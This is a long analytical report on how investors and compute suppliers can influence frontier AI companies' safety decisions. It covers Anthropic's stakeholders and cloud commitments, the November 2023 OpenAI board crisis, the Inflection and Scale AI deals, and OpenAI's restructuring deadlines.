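| Google | $10 billion | Sells it computing power, offers up to $10 billion more financing and competes with it |
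| NVIDIA | $10 billion | Makes chips that Anthropic uses, mostly through other companies |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Supplies chips and will buy up to $2.5 billion more stock as Anthropic receives and deploys them |
| Broadcom | $1 billion | Leases it chips and lends it the rent |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | Sells it computing power and buys its models |
| Micron | $1 billion | Makes memory for AI chips |
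| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | Belongs to TSMC, which manufactures AI chips |

Together these purchases came to only 2.4% of the company. The precedent matters more than the size of the stake, because Anthropic may want the same suppliers to invest again. The buyers also did not promise to hold their new shares for a minimum period, so a supplier that disliked one of Anthropic's decisions could sell as soon as securities law allowed. However, selling 12 million shares, the number Broadcom bought, would hardly move the price of a company with 13 billion shares.

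### The bills that don't depend on use

A minimum-spend commitment requires a customer to pay a supplier a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has made such commitments to the three largest cloud companies. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the figures for Google and Amazon from a November 2 amendment to the prospectus. Microsoft's minimum rose from $44.9 billion in that amendment to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

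| Supplier | Minimum spending | End of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | Mid-2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion | June 2033 |

If Anthropic spends less than it promised Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. Zinner explains that it can end its agreement with Google, Amazon or Microsoft only if that supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. A safety pause doesn't give it the right to end the agreements, although Sean points out that it pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity.

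Other contracts are easier to cancel. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is running. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel to save money during a pause. But SpaceXAI also develops the Grok models, so a direct competitor could withdraw a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months without giving a reason.

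Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments stretching to 2045, of which $70.7 billion falls due by the end of September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of this is avoidable. About $214 billion of the total was subject to conditions or termination rights in early November, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

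Even a careful reader of Anthropic's prospectus would miss some of the company's obligations. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's filing with those of its partners and found 18 business relationships, only four of which were named in both companies' filings. The internet company Akamai disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Anyone checking a company's contracts should also search its suppliers' filings.

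### What a delayed release would cost

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, draws attention to a mismatch: Anthropic must pay its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time. A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a mission decision. Suppose Anthropic delays an important model for safety reasons and loses a quarter of its revenue for a year. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

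- Without the delay, revenue stays at the $17.0 billion that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year. This is pessimistic, because revenue has been growing very fast.
- The year begins on October 1, 2026, and all $70.7 billion of commitments falls due in it.
- Salaries and other costs come to $10 billion. Anthropic has not published such a forecast, and the real figure could be quite different.
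- Anthropic starts with $248 billion, its $131 billion from before the listing plus about $117 billion in proceeds.

| | No delay | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $68 billion | $51 billion |
| Contractual bills | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Other costs | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Shortfall | $12.7 billion | $29.7 billion |
| Cash left after a year, with no new financing | $235.3 billion | $218.3 billion |
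| Google's remaining $10 billion | Available if Anthropic meets the conditions | Google may be able to defer it |
| Amazon's remaining $15 billion | Available as capacity arrives | Later, if Anthropic slows its expansion |

The delay costs Anthropic $17 billion in revenue without reducing its bills. At worst, Anthropic would also have to wait for $25 billion from Google and Amazon. It could save at least $9 billion by the end of September 2027 by canceling the SpaceXAI contracts at the first opportunity, and it could cover some of Broadcom's rent with notes. Even if it did neither, it would finish the year with more than $200 billion.

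Google might not get the right to defer anything. The test uses Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and Anthropic was much smaller a year ago. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if it lost a quarter of its sales, its revenue for the year to September 2027 would be $51 billion, well above the total for the year before. It would miss the undisclosed revenue targets only if they rise steeply.

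Anthropic can therefore afford a single delay, and it couldn't honestly blame its suppliers' contracts for rushing out a model in the coming year. But if the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, which Anthropic can't pay for very long from $68 billion of revenue. Its commitments depend on rapid growth, so a safety decision that stopped its growth for several years would force it to find new money or renegotiate.

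Before it signs, a company can reduce this pressure by asking investors to suspend revenue tests for up to six months when the board certifies a safety delay, and by paying suppliers for the right to postpone deliveries. These terms would cost something, but if an investor or supplier refused them at any price, the company would learn how that party might react to a delay.

### The hold-up problem

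A company that depends on a supplier that is hard to replace faces what economists call the hold-up problem. Once a company has made an investment that is worth much more inside a particular business relationship than outside it, the other side can demand better terms. Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian analyzed this problem in 1978 in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

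Suppose Quayside spends a year adapting its software to one supplier's chips. Moving to a competitor would cost $80 million in engineering and lost time. When the contract comes up for renewal, the supplier can raise the price by almost $80 million before Quayside would be better off leaving. It could instead ask for something other than money, such as an earlier release of Quayside's next model. If Quayside already ran half of its work on a second supplier's chips, moving the rest might cost only $20 million, and the supplier could demand much less.

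The usual remedy is a long-term contract that fixes the price and quantity in advance. Anthropic's agreements with the cloud companies give it this kind of protection against threats, since a supplier that withheld promised capacity because it disliked a safety decision would be breaking the contract. But Anthropic had to accept minimum payments in return, which make a pause more expensive.

Long contracts protect Anthropic only partly. It will need more capacity than it has ordered, and suppliers can decide on what terms to provide it. The cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A cloud company could hurt Anthropic by promoting other models to those customers while still supplying chips.

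Anthropic's defenders can reply that it has spread its business across several suppliers. In a statement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic listed new capacity from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX, and said Claude was the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds. If one supplier made unreasonable demands, Anthropic could send new orders to the others.

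This reply is sound for small disputes, but in large ones it matters that the suppliers are less separate than the list suggests. Google and Broadcom provide the same family of chips, TPUs, and TSMC manufactures chips for nearly everyone in the industry. Amazon is still Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner, so its share of the work would be the hardest to move. While computing power is scarce, no other supplier is likely to have gigawatts to spare at short notice.

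The suppliers also need Anthropic. At the listing price, Amazon's shares and unconverted notes were worth about $289 billion, and Google's shares about $147 billion. Either company would destroy part of its own investment by cutting Anthropic off. Broadcom has taken on a different risk. *Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026), by the lenders Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley, announced that a new company would borrow to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom agreed to support the chips' resale value, for an amount equal to the safest part of the loans. If Anthropic failed and the chips sold for little, Broadcom could have to make up much of the difference.

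Mutual dependence makes a supplier unlikely to ruin Anthropic, but it doesn't make the supplier more willing to accept a delay. A company with $289 billion at stake in Anthropic's success has more reason to care when the next model comes out than one that only sells it chips. Its executives would probably argue against a delay in conversation rather than threaten to withhold computing power.

The contracts show only that suppliers have certain rights. Zinner cautions against inferring from them that any supplier has pressured Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that one has. But pressure applied in private would leave little evidence, so the lack of it is only mildly reassuring.

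### What regulators found

Competition authorities can demand documents that outsiders never see. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. A year earlier, the FTC had ordered all five companies to hand over information.

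The staff found that the cloud companies had received large financial stakes and certain rights to consultation, some control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services, which the report described as circular spending. The cloud companies also gained access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and for other AI companies to obtain computing power and skilled engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

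The report confirms that investors without ordinary votes can get information and some control by contract. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the FTC was looking for harm to competition and did not examine whether any investor had influenced a release.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied a test more relevant to whether a company can protect its mission. It can review a deal if one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, which is a lower standard than control. A stake with more than 25% of the votes normally meets this standard, and the CMA may examine stakes of 15% or more. Smaller stakes can also qualify when combined with board seats, financing or commercial dependence. Google's cap of 14.99% is just below the 15% level, though Google may have chosen it for other reasons.

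The CMA reached three different results:

- It decided in September 2024 that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. It did not need to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never acquired control. Because the level of influence had not changed enough to count as a new merger, the CMA could not take the case further.

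Only the second decision found that an investor had no influence over Anthropic, and it is out of date. Google had invested a few billion dollars at the time, but has since bought about $20 billion more of Anthropic's stock and obtained a minimum-spend commitment of $121.3 billion. A new review might still reach the same conclusion, because Anthropic has also become less dependent on any one source of money.

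The Microsoft decision is more informative. The CMA found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy even though it had no ordinary shareholder vote over the nonprofit that controlled the company. The CMA decided that this influence fell short of control, taking into account that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing power. That supports the argument for having several suppliers. OpenAI had far fewer alternatives in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive and Microsoft took his side.

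## What investors can do in a crisis: OpenAI, Inflection AI and Scale AI

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a seat on its board. When the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, Microsoft's executives learned of it minutes before he did. Altman and the Microsoft executives then discussed who should sit on a new board, and he had his job back four days after his dismissal.

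### A nonprofit in charge of a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founders had tried to keep investors from gaining this kind of power. In March 2019 they created a for-profit subsidiary, a partnership that employed most of the staff. According to OpenAI (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's duty to its charter, a statement of its mission, ahead of their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could own such stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

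The partnership also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining" because it was larger than 90% of public companies. She wrote this in a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among court exhibits.

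By January 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That was about seven times its $13 billion investment. The figure was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, and four such increases would take it to about $191 billion. In November 2023 investors were preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a price that valued the whole company at $86 billion. Microsoft was so far below its cap that it had the same reasons to want growth as an investor without a cap.

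The nonprofit stood to gain much less unless OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, testified that under the 2023 terms OpenAI had to earn $275 billion to pay everyone's capped returns. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, or about 2% (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

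### What Microsoft got instead of votes

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another billion. In return it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. Further deals followed in 2021 and 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that by then the license was exclusive, except that OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

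Microsoft had some formal control too. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 described "Major Decisions" that needed the consent of investors who had contributed a majority of the money. They included changes to the company's structure, payouts, mergers and dissolution. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money, so it could block any of them alone. GeekWire's list of these decisions does not include choosing the chief executive.

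One clause that favored the nonprofit excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities, from Microsoft's rights. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI, so in principle the directors could cut off their largest investor's access just when the technology became most dangerous. Piedmont Exedra and GeekWire report that Microsoft obtained rights to later technology in the 2025 restructuring, while Luciano-Adams dates those rights to 2023. Either way, the clause was useless in the 2023 crisis, because to invoke it the directors would have had to declare that AGI already existed.

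Microsoft's money had begun to shape OpenAI's priorities before the crisis. Mira Murati, who later became chief technology officer, testified that the goal people at OpenAI cited most often in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told her that the company needed to reach it to keep Microsoft investing. OpenAI enlarged its sales team. This was in effect milestone funding, although Murati was describing what Altman had told his staff, not a contract term.

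### November 2023, day by day

Much of the evidence about that week comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk, a co-founder who had left in 2018, accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. His lawyers chose which exhibits to file, and the witnesses had reputations to protect. A jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

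The dispute began inside the board. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had thought for at least a year about removing Altman. In October 2025 testimony, posted on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. At the independent directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo, based largely on screenshots from Murati, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman told it. She and fellow director Helen Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media a year before the dispute.

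On the evening of Thursday, November 16, the four directors who wanted Altman out told Murati that she would replace him. On Friday she warned Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board, and he quit within hours. The head of research and several other researchers resigned that night. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised to follow.

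On Friday, Nadella (2023) publicly assured customers in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" under a long-term agreement and would keep working with Murati. On Saturday morning he texted Altman that he had an idea. By that evening, Microsoft's lawyers had papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday.

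Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. He did not know which side had proposed it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call and sounded excited. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", but the other directors were much more receptive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not describe.

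On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had been trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, together with colleagues from OpenAI.

The staff letter came on Monday, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. The signatories wrote that they might join the new Microsoft subsidiary, which had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees", unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s* (2023). Sutskever was one of them. The three remaining directors refused to give in, although venture investors were exploring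 a lawsuit and Thrive Capital, which was leading the purchase of staff shares, was working for Altman's return.

They agreed to a settlement on Tuesday. While negotiating, Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, what they thought of possible directors. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* identified her after the court released an uncensored copy of the messages. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

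That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that the board would have three members. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, would chair it. The other two members would be the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman.

### The job offers mattered most

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave more credible and gave Altman more leverage, Luciano-Adams reports. Toner had an interest in blaming an outsider for her defeat, but the staff letter supports her account, because in it the employees named Microsoft as the place they would go.

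Microsoft's offer would also let all the employees move at once and keep working under the same leaders. A researcher who resigned alone would lose colleagues, computing power and unvested stock. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher, but a team scattered among several employers could not have carried on its work.

Microsoft was prepared to spend roughly $25 billion to match the employees' pay and unvested stock, an estimate Nadella confirmed, according to GeekWire. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion.

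Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's most extreme threat, which was to close the company. OpenAI's executives had warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit that believes its company has become dangerous might prefer to close it. But once Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, closing OpenAI would only have moved the work to a larger company that no nonprofit controlled.

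Microsoft's technology rights made this possible. Without a license, the new team would have had to rebuild years of work or face a lawsuit from OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position would have survived even if OpenAI had imploded, saying "It all just doesn't disappear," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Microsoft had held a license since 2019, so the license alone would not have moved the directors, and it became a serious threat only in combination with the staff.

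The employees' financial interests probably mattered too, although nobody has measured how much. Thrive and possibly other investors had offered to buy employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation, in a sale due to close in early December. They had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. If Altman returned, employees could expect to sell their shares. If they followed him to Microsoft, they could hope Microsoft would make up their losses. Staying at OpenAI under another chief executive was the choice most likely to cost them money. Many surely signed out of loyalty or anger as well, and Sutskever said he had not been worried about his shares.

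In theory, computing power was Microsoft's strongest means of putting pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's only major supplier, and it had delivered only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, a significant part of which was cloud computing instead of cash. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, concluded that this gave Microsoft significant leverage. But no document or testimony shows Microsoft threatening to withhold money or computing power, and Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. The directors knew how dependent OpenAI was on Microsoft, so Nadella may not have needed to threaten or demand anything.

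The venture investors had less effect. They had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their stakes, which would have made a lawsuit hard to win. On Monday, the person who predicted legal action could not say what form it would take.

### How far the board defeated itself

A different explanation is that the directors lost because they had prepared badly and misjudged the staff. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents for the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors led to his dismissal, which was hurried and came without a full inquiry, notice to important stakeholders or a chance for him to respond. The directors had not expected to destabilize the company.

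Sutskever, who had wanted the dismissal, largely agreed. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". He had believed Murati's accounts of events, some of which she had not witnessed. It had not occurred to him to question the other people his memo named. He had not expected the employees to "feel strongly either way".

The board also stayed silent at a bad time. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had never given them written evidence. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that even Shear, whom the directors had picked, threatened to resign unless they showed him proof. Murati could have told the staff that her own complaints had helped cause the dismissal, but she did not. Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind"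 (quoted in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

The timing supports this explanation. Researchers resigned on Friday night, and employees promised to follow them, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, so Altman would have had a large following without Nadella's help.

But his followers would have had nowhere comparable to go. Investors would surely have funded a new company, but it would have started without a supercomputer or a license to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said he made his offer partly to prevent this. The board's mistakes caused the revolt, and Microsoft's offer let employees make a threat to leave that the directors could not wait out. If the directors had published convincing evidence on Friday, fewer employees might have signed, and Microsoft's offer might have attracted a few dozen people instead of nearly everyone.

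The WilmerHale review also has limits, because Taylor and Summers, who supervised it, owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and OpenAI released only a summary. Its most important finding for a safety-focused company is that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Altman's dismissal was therefore a mission decision only in the broad sense that the directors were trying to keep their ability to make such decisions. A board can't enforce a delay that its chief executive opposes if it can't believe what he says or can't replace him.

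The directors won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, although the staff had demanded that everyone resign. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024 and submitted to an investigation. Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted, since Summers became a director even though Smith had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's opinions.

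Nobody on OpenAI's side seems to have asked what a new director knew about AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for the board came from that field, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the challenge. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with it. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in March 2024.

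### The observer seat

Nadella said that week that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He got a modest change. No investor received a vote on the board, but Altman and Taylor announced at the end of November that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*).

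A Microsoft observer on the board would probably have heard about the plan to dismiss Altman, or the directors would have had to exclude the observer and so reveal that something was wrong. Either way, Microsoft would have had more than 15 minutes to react.

Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining its ties to OpenAI. Apple had reportedly been due to receive a similar role but did not take it up. Meyer (2024) welcomed the outcome in *It’s for the best that Microsoft and Apple won’t be observing OpenAI’s*. Microsoft lost little, because it kept its license, its veto over major decisions and the right to station employees inside OpenAI.

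### Taking the people and leaving the company

OpenAI's staff never had to carry out their threat to leave, but the leaders of Inflection AI and Scale AI did leave to join an investor. In both cases, the investor hired them without buying control of the company.

Inflection AI, the Californian public benefit corporation behind the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from Microsoft and others. During OpenAI's crisis, Inflection's chief executive, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, called the events "so sad" and invited OpenAI's researchers to "come run with us", The Irish Times reported. Four months later, in March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, his Inflection co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of the company's roughly 70 employees.

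Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive license to its models. About $30 million of that was reportedly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Reid Hoffman, another co-founder, said that investors would profit from the deal. They therefore had little reason to resist, even though Inflection was losing the people they had invested in.

Inflection survived under a new chief executive, Sean White, but stopped trying to build frontier models and began selling AI tools to businesses. Its charter still committed it to a public benefit, but the people who might have pursued that benefit while building frontier models now worked for Microsoft.

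Scale AI, which was not founded on safety, prepares the data that other companies use to train their models. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI and took a few colleagues with him, but kept his seat on Scale's board. Most of the money went to Scale's existing shareholders, including employees.

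Meta gained less formal control than someone who bought a single ordinary share. But Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, planned to take its business elsewhere, and OpenAI wound down its work with Scale. Both compete with Meta and had been giving Scale material that could reveal what they were developing. A month after the deal, Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14% of its workforce.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Inflection AI, 2024 | Scale AI, 2025 |
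|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Microsoft | Microsoft | Meta |
| Did the leaders want to go? | Only if the board refused to reinstate them | Yes | Yes |
| What the investor obtained | A say in choosing the new board | The leaders, most of the staff and a license | The chief executive, a few staff and 49% of the value |
| New votes for the investor | None | None | None |
| What became of the company | It grew rapidly under Altman | It left the frontier | It lost major customers and cut jobs |

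The Inflection and Scale deals show that an investor can take the most valuable part of an AI company, its employees, without acquiring the company. Both companies agreed to their deals, so neither case shows an investor doing this against a board's wishes. Share classes and trusts protect a company's charter and board seats, but they don't stop employees from leaving.

### What a board can prepare

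A board that may someday overrule or dismiss its chief executive should be able to explain its decision the same day. Beforehand, it can write down its reasons, decide how much it can tell the staff and have outside lawyers interview the witnesses. It also needs a successor who has agreed to defend the decision in public. OpenAI's board had three chief executives in three days, and its first choice had less than 24 hours' notice. These preparations make secrecy harder, because every additional person involved might warn the chief executive. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear". A permanent lawyer and a small staff who report only to the independent directors would reduce that risk and cost a few million dollars a year.

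Paying staff to stay takes more planning. Suppose Quayside, the invented AI developer that raised $300 million, has 40 researchers it could not replace. The board promises each of them $2 million for staying a year after any change of chief executive or any safety delay longer than three months. If they all stayed, Quayside would owe $80 million, or eight months of its normal spending. The board would have to set that cash aside in advance. A rich strategic investor could still outbid Quayside, so the bonus would mainly help keep people who were undecided.

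The board can also avoid making a contested decision while employees are waiting to sell shares. It could complete the sale first, although some employees might then take their money and leave. Regular small sales would leave less at stake on any one date, but they would use up investor demand that the company might want for its own share sales.

Quayside could also give a strategic investor a license that narrows if the investor hires more than, say, a tenth of its researchers within a year. The investor would then have to choose between hiring more of them and keeping the full license. It would pay less for such a license, and it might refuse if it feared that Quayside would collapse and leave it with nothing. A promise not to recruit Quayside's staff would cost Quayside less but be less reliable, because agreements between employers not to hire each other's workers can break competition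 law. Such agreements also restrict employees who have done nothing wrong.

A second supplier of computing power would make it easier for the remaining staff to carry on after a dispute. OpenAI has since added several suppliers, but it has had to adapt its systems to different equipment and sign more long-term contracts.

The board should also decide who will choose new directors if the current ones resign. OpenAI's directors had to negotiate over their own replacements with the man they had dismissed, while he consulted their largest investor. Anthropic's trustees are better placed because they can fill four board seats without asking Amazon or Google. But if the directors they elected dismissed Dario Amodei, those directors would also need the staff to stay. A list of candidates who understand AI safety and have agreed to serve at short notice would require little except the effort of keeping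 it current.

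## When money depends on changing the company's structure: OpenAI from 2024

Microsoft gained influence over OpenAI's board during the crisis of November 2023. Over the next two years, ordinary funding contracts gave investors influence over the company's whole structure. The nonprofit's directors decided whether it should keep control of the business and whether it should keep its claim on profits above the investors' caps, and no investor could vote on either decision.

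A contract can still attach financial consequences to such a decision. The investor pays now, but may reclaim the money or withhold the next installment if the directors have not changed the structure by a set date. The directors remain free to refuse, but if the company has already spent the money or planned around it, they must find the same sum elsewhere.

### Two deadlines

On October 2, 2024, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Thrive Capital led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX took part. Investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not become a for-profit company within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024).

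Other reports describe the penalty differently. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* says that some investors could renegotiate or take back their funds. The newsletter The Peak, citing documents seen by The New York Times, says the investment would turn into debt. These accounts may describe the same arrangement, since an investor whose shares become a loan can demand repayment, but OpenAI has not published the contracts.

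Repayment would have been hard. OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to Georgetown University's research center CSET (2024). At that rate it would use up $6.6 billion in about 16 months, before the two years ended.

OpenAI's executives may also have wanted the change. CSET reports that OpenAI told investors it would restructure, so the investors' condition may have held the company to its executives' own plan. Such a condition can help executives persuade a reluctant board, because they can say that refusing would cost billions. No public evidence shows whether anyone at OpenAI used it that way.

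SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, set a much more expensive deadline on March 31, 2025. It agreed to invest up to $40 billion, of which it planned to pass $10 billion on to other investors. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) gives the terms:

| | If OpenAI met the condition by the end of 2025 | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
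| Due in December 2025 | Up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | Up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

The deadline could move to early 2026 in some circumstances. To meet the condition, OpenAI's for-profit arm had to complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". A waterfall is the order in which a company pays its owners, and OpenAI's included the profit caps. SoftBank wanted convertible preferred shares in a new company instead. These would return SoftBank's money first if someone bought OpenAI, and would turn into common shares if OpenAI went public.

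SoftBank's announcement does not require the nonprofit to give up control. But the nonprofit owned the profits above the caps, so only its directors could agree to exchange them for something else. If they had refused, OpenAI would have lost up to $20 billion in funding.

### The plan and its reversal

In a December 2024 blog post explaining its plan to restructure, OpenAI said it needed to raise more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", as quoted by Fortune (2024). Fortune added that the existing structure and the cap on profits might have put off some potential investors. Under the plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and the nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer oversee it.

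In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that the company had used it to recruit staff. Later that month, other former employees signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, along with law professors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. They warned that the restructuring plan would end both the profit caps and the public's power to enforce the mission. Attorneys general can sue a charity that abandons its purpose, but only stockholders can sue a PBC's directors for neglecting the company's public purpose.

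The attorneys general had power over the plan because OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and held charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on October 9, 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

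In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the company would still create a PBC and remove the profit caps. The Delaware Department of Justice says the change came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Jennings had an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also said it had decided after talking to both offices.

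OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. On December 26, five days before the deadline, SoftBank paid its final $22.5 billion, which brought its stake to about 11%. Both figures are from SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

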